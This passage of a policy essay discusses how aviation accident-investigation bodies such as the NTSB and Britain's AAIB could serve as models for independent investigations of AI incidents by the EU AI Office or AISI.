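Two provisions of the American law would suit AI investigations well. The board may not release cockpit voice recordings but can publish the relevant parts of a transcript, and the same compromise might work for a model's raw reasoning. People suing for damages cannot use the board's reports as evidence, so a company has less to fear from cooperating.

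The EU AI Office could not easily copy this arrangement because it is the regulator. If an AI model it supervised caused serious harm, the Office would be investigating a possible failure of its own supervision.

Legal protection against dismissal has limits too. The president may remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet Trump dismissed one, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The board's investigations are also slow. It took more than 17 months to finish the Alaska Airlines case, and a developer might replace its best model several times in that period.

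An investigator can be independent without leaving its ministry. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport, but the law forbids it to take instructions from anyone on how it conducts an investigation. A similar rule for AISI would cost very little, but it would not give the institute evidence that a developer refused to share.
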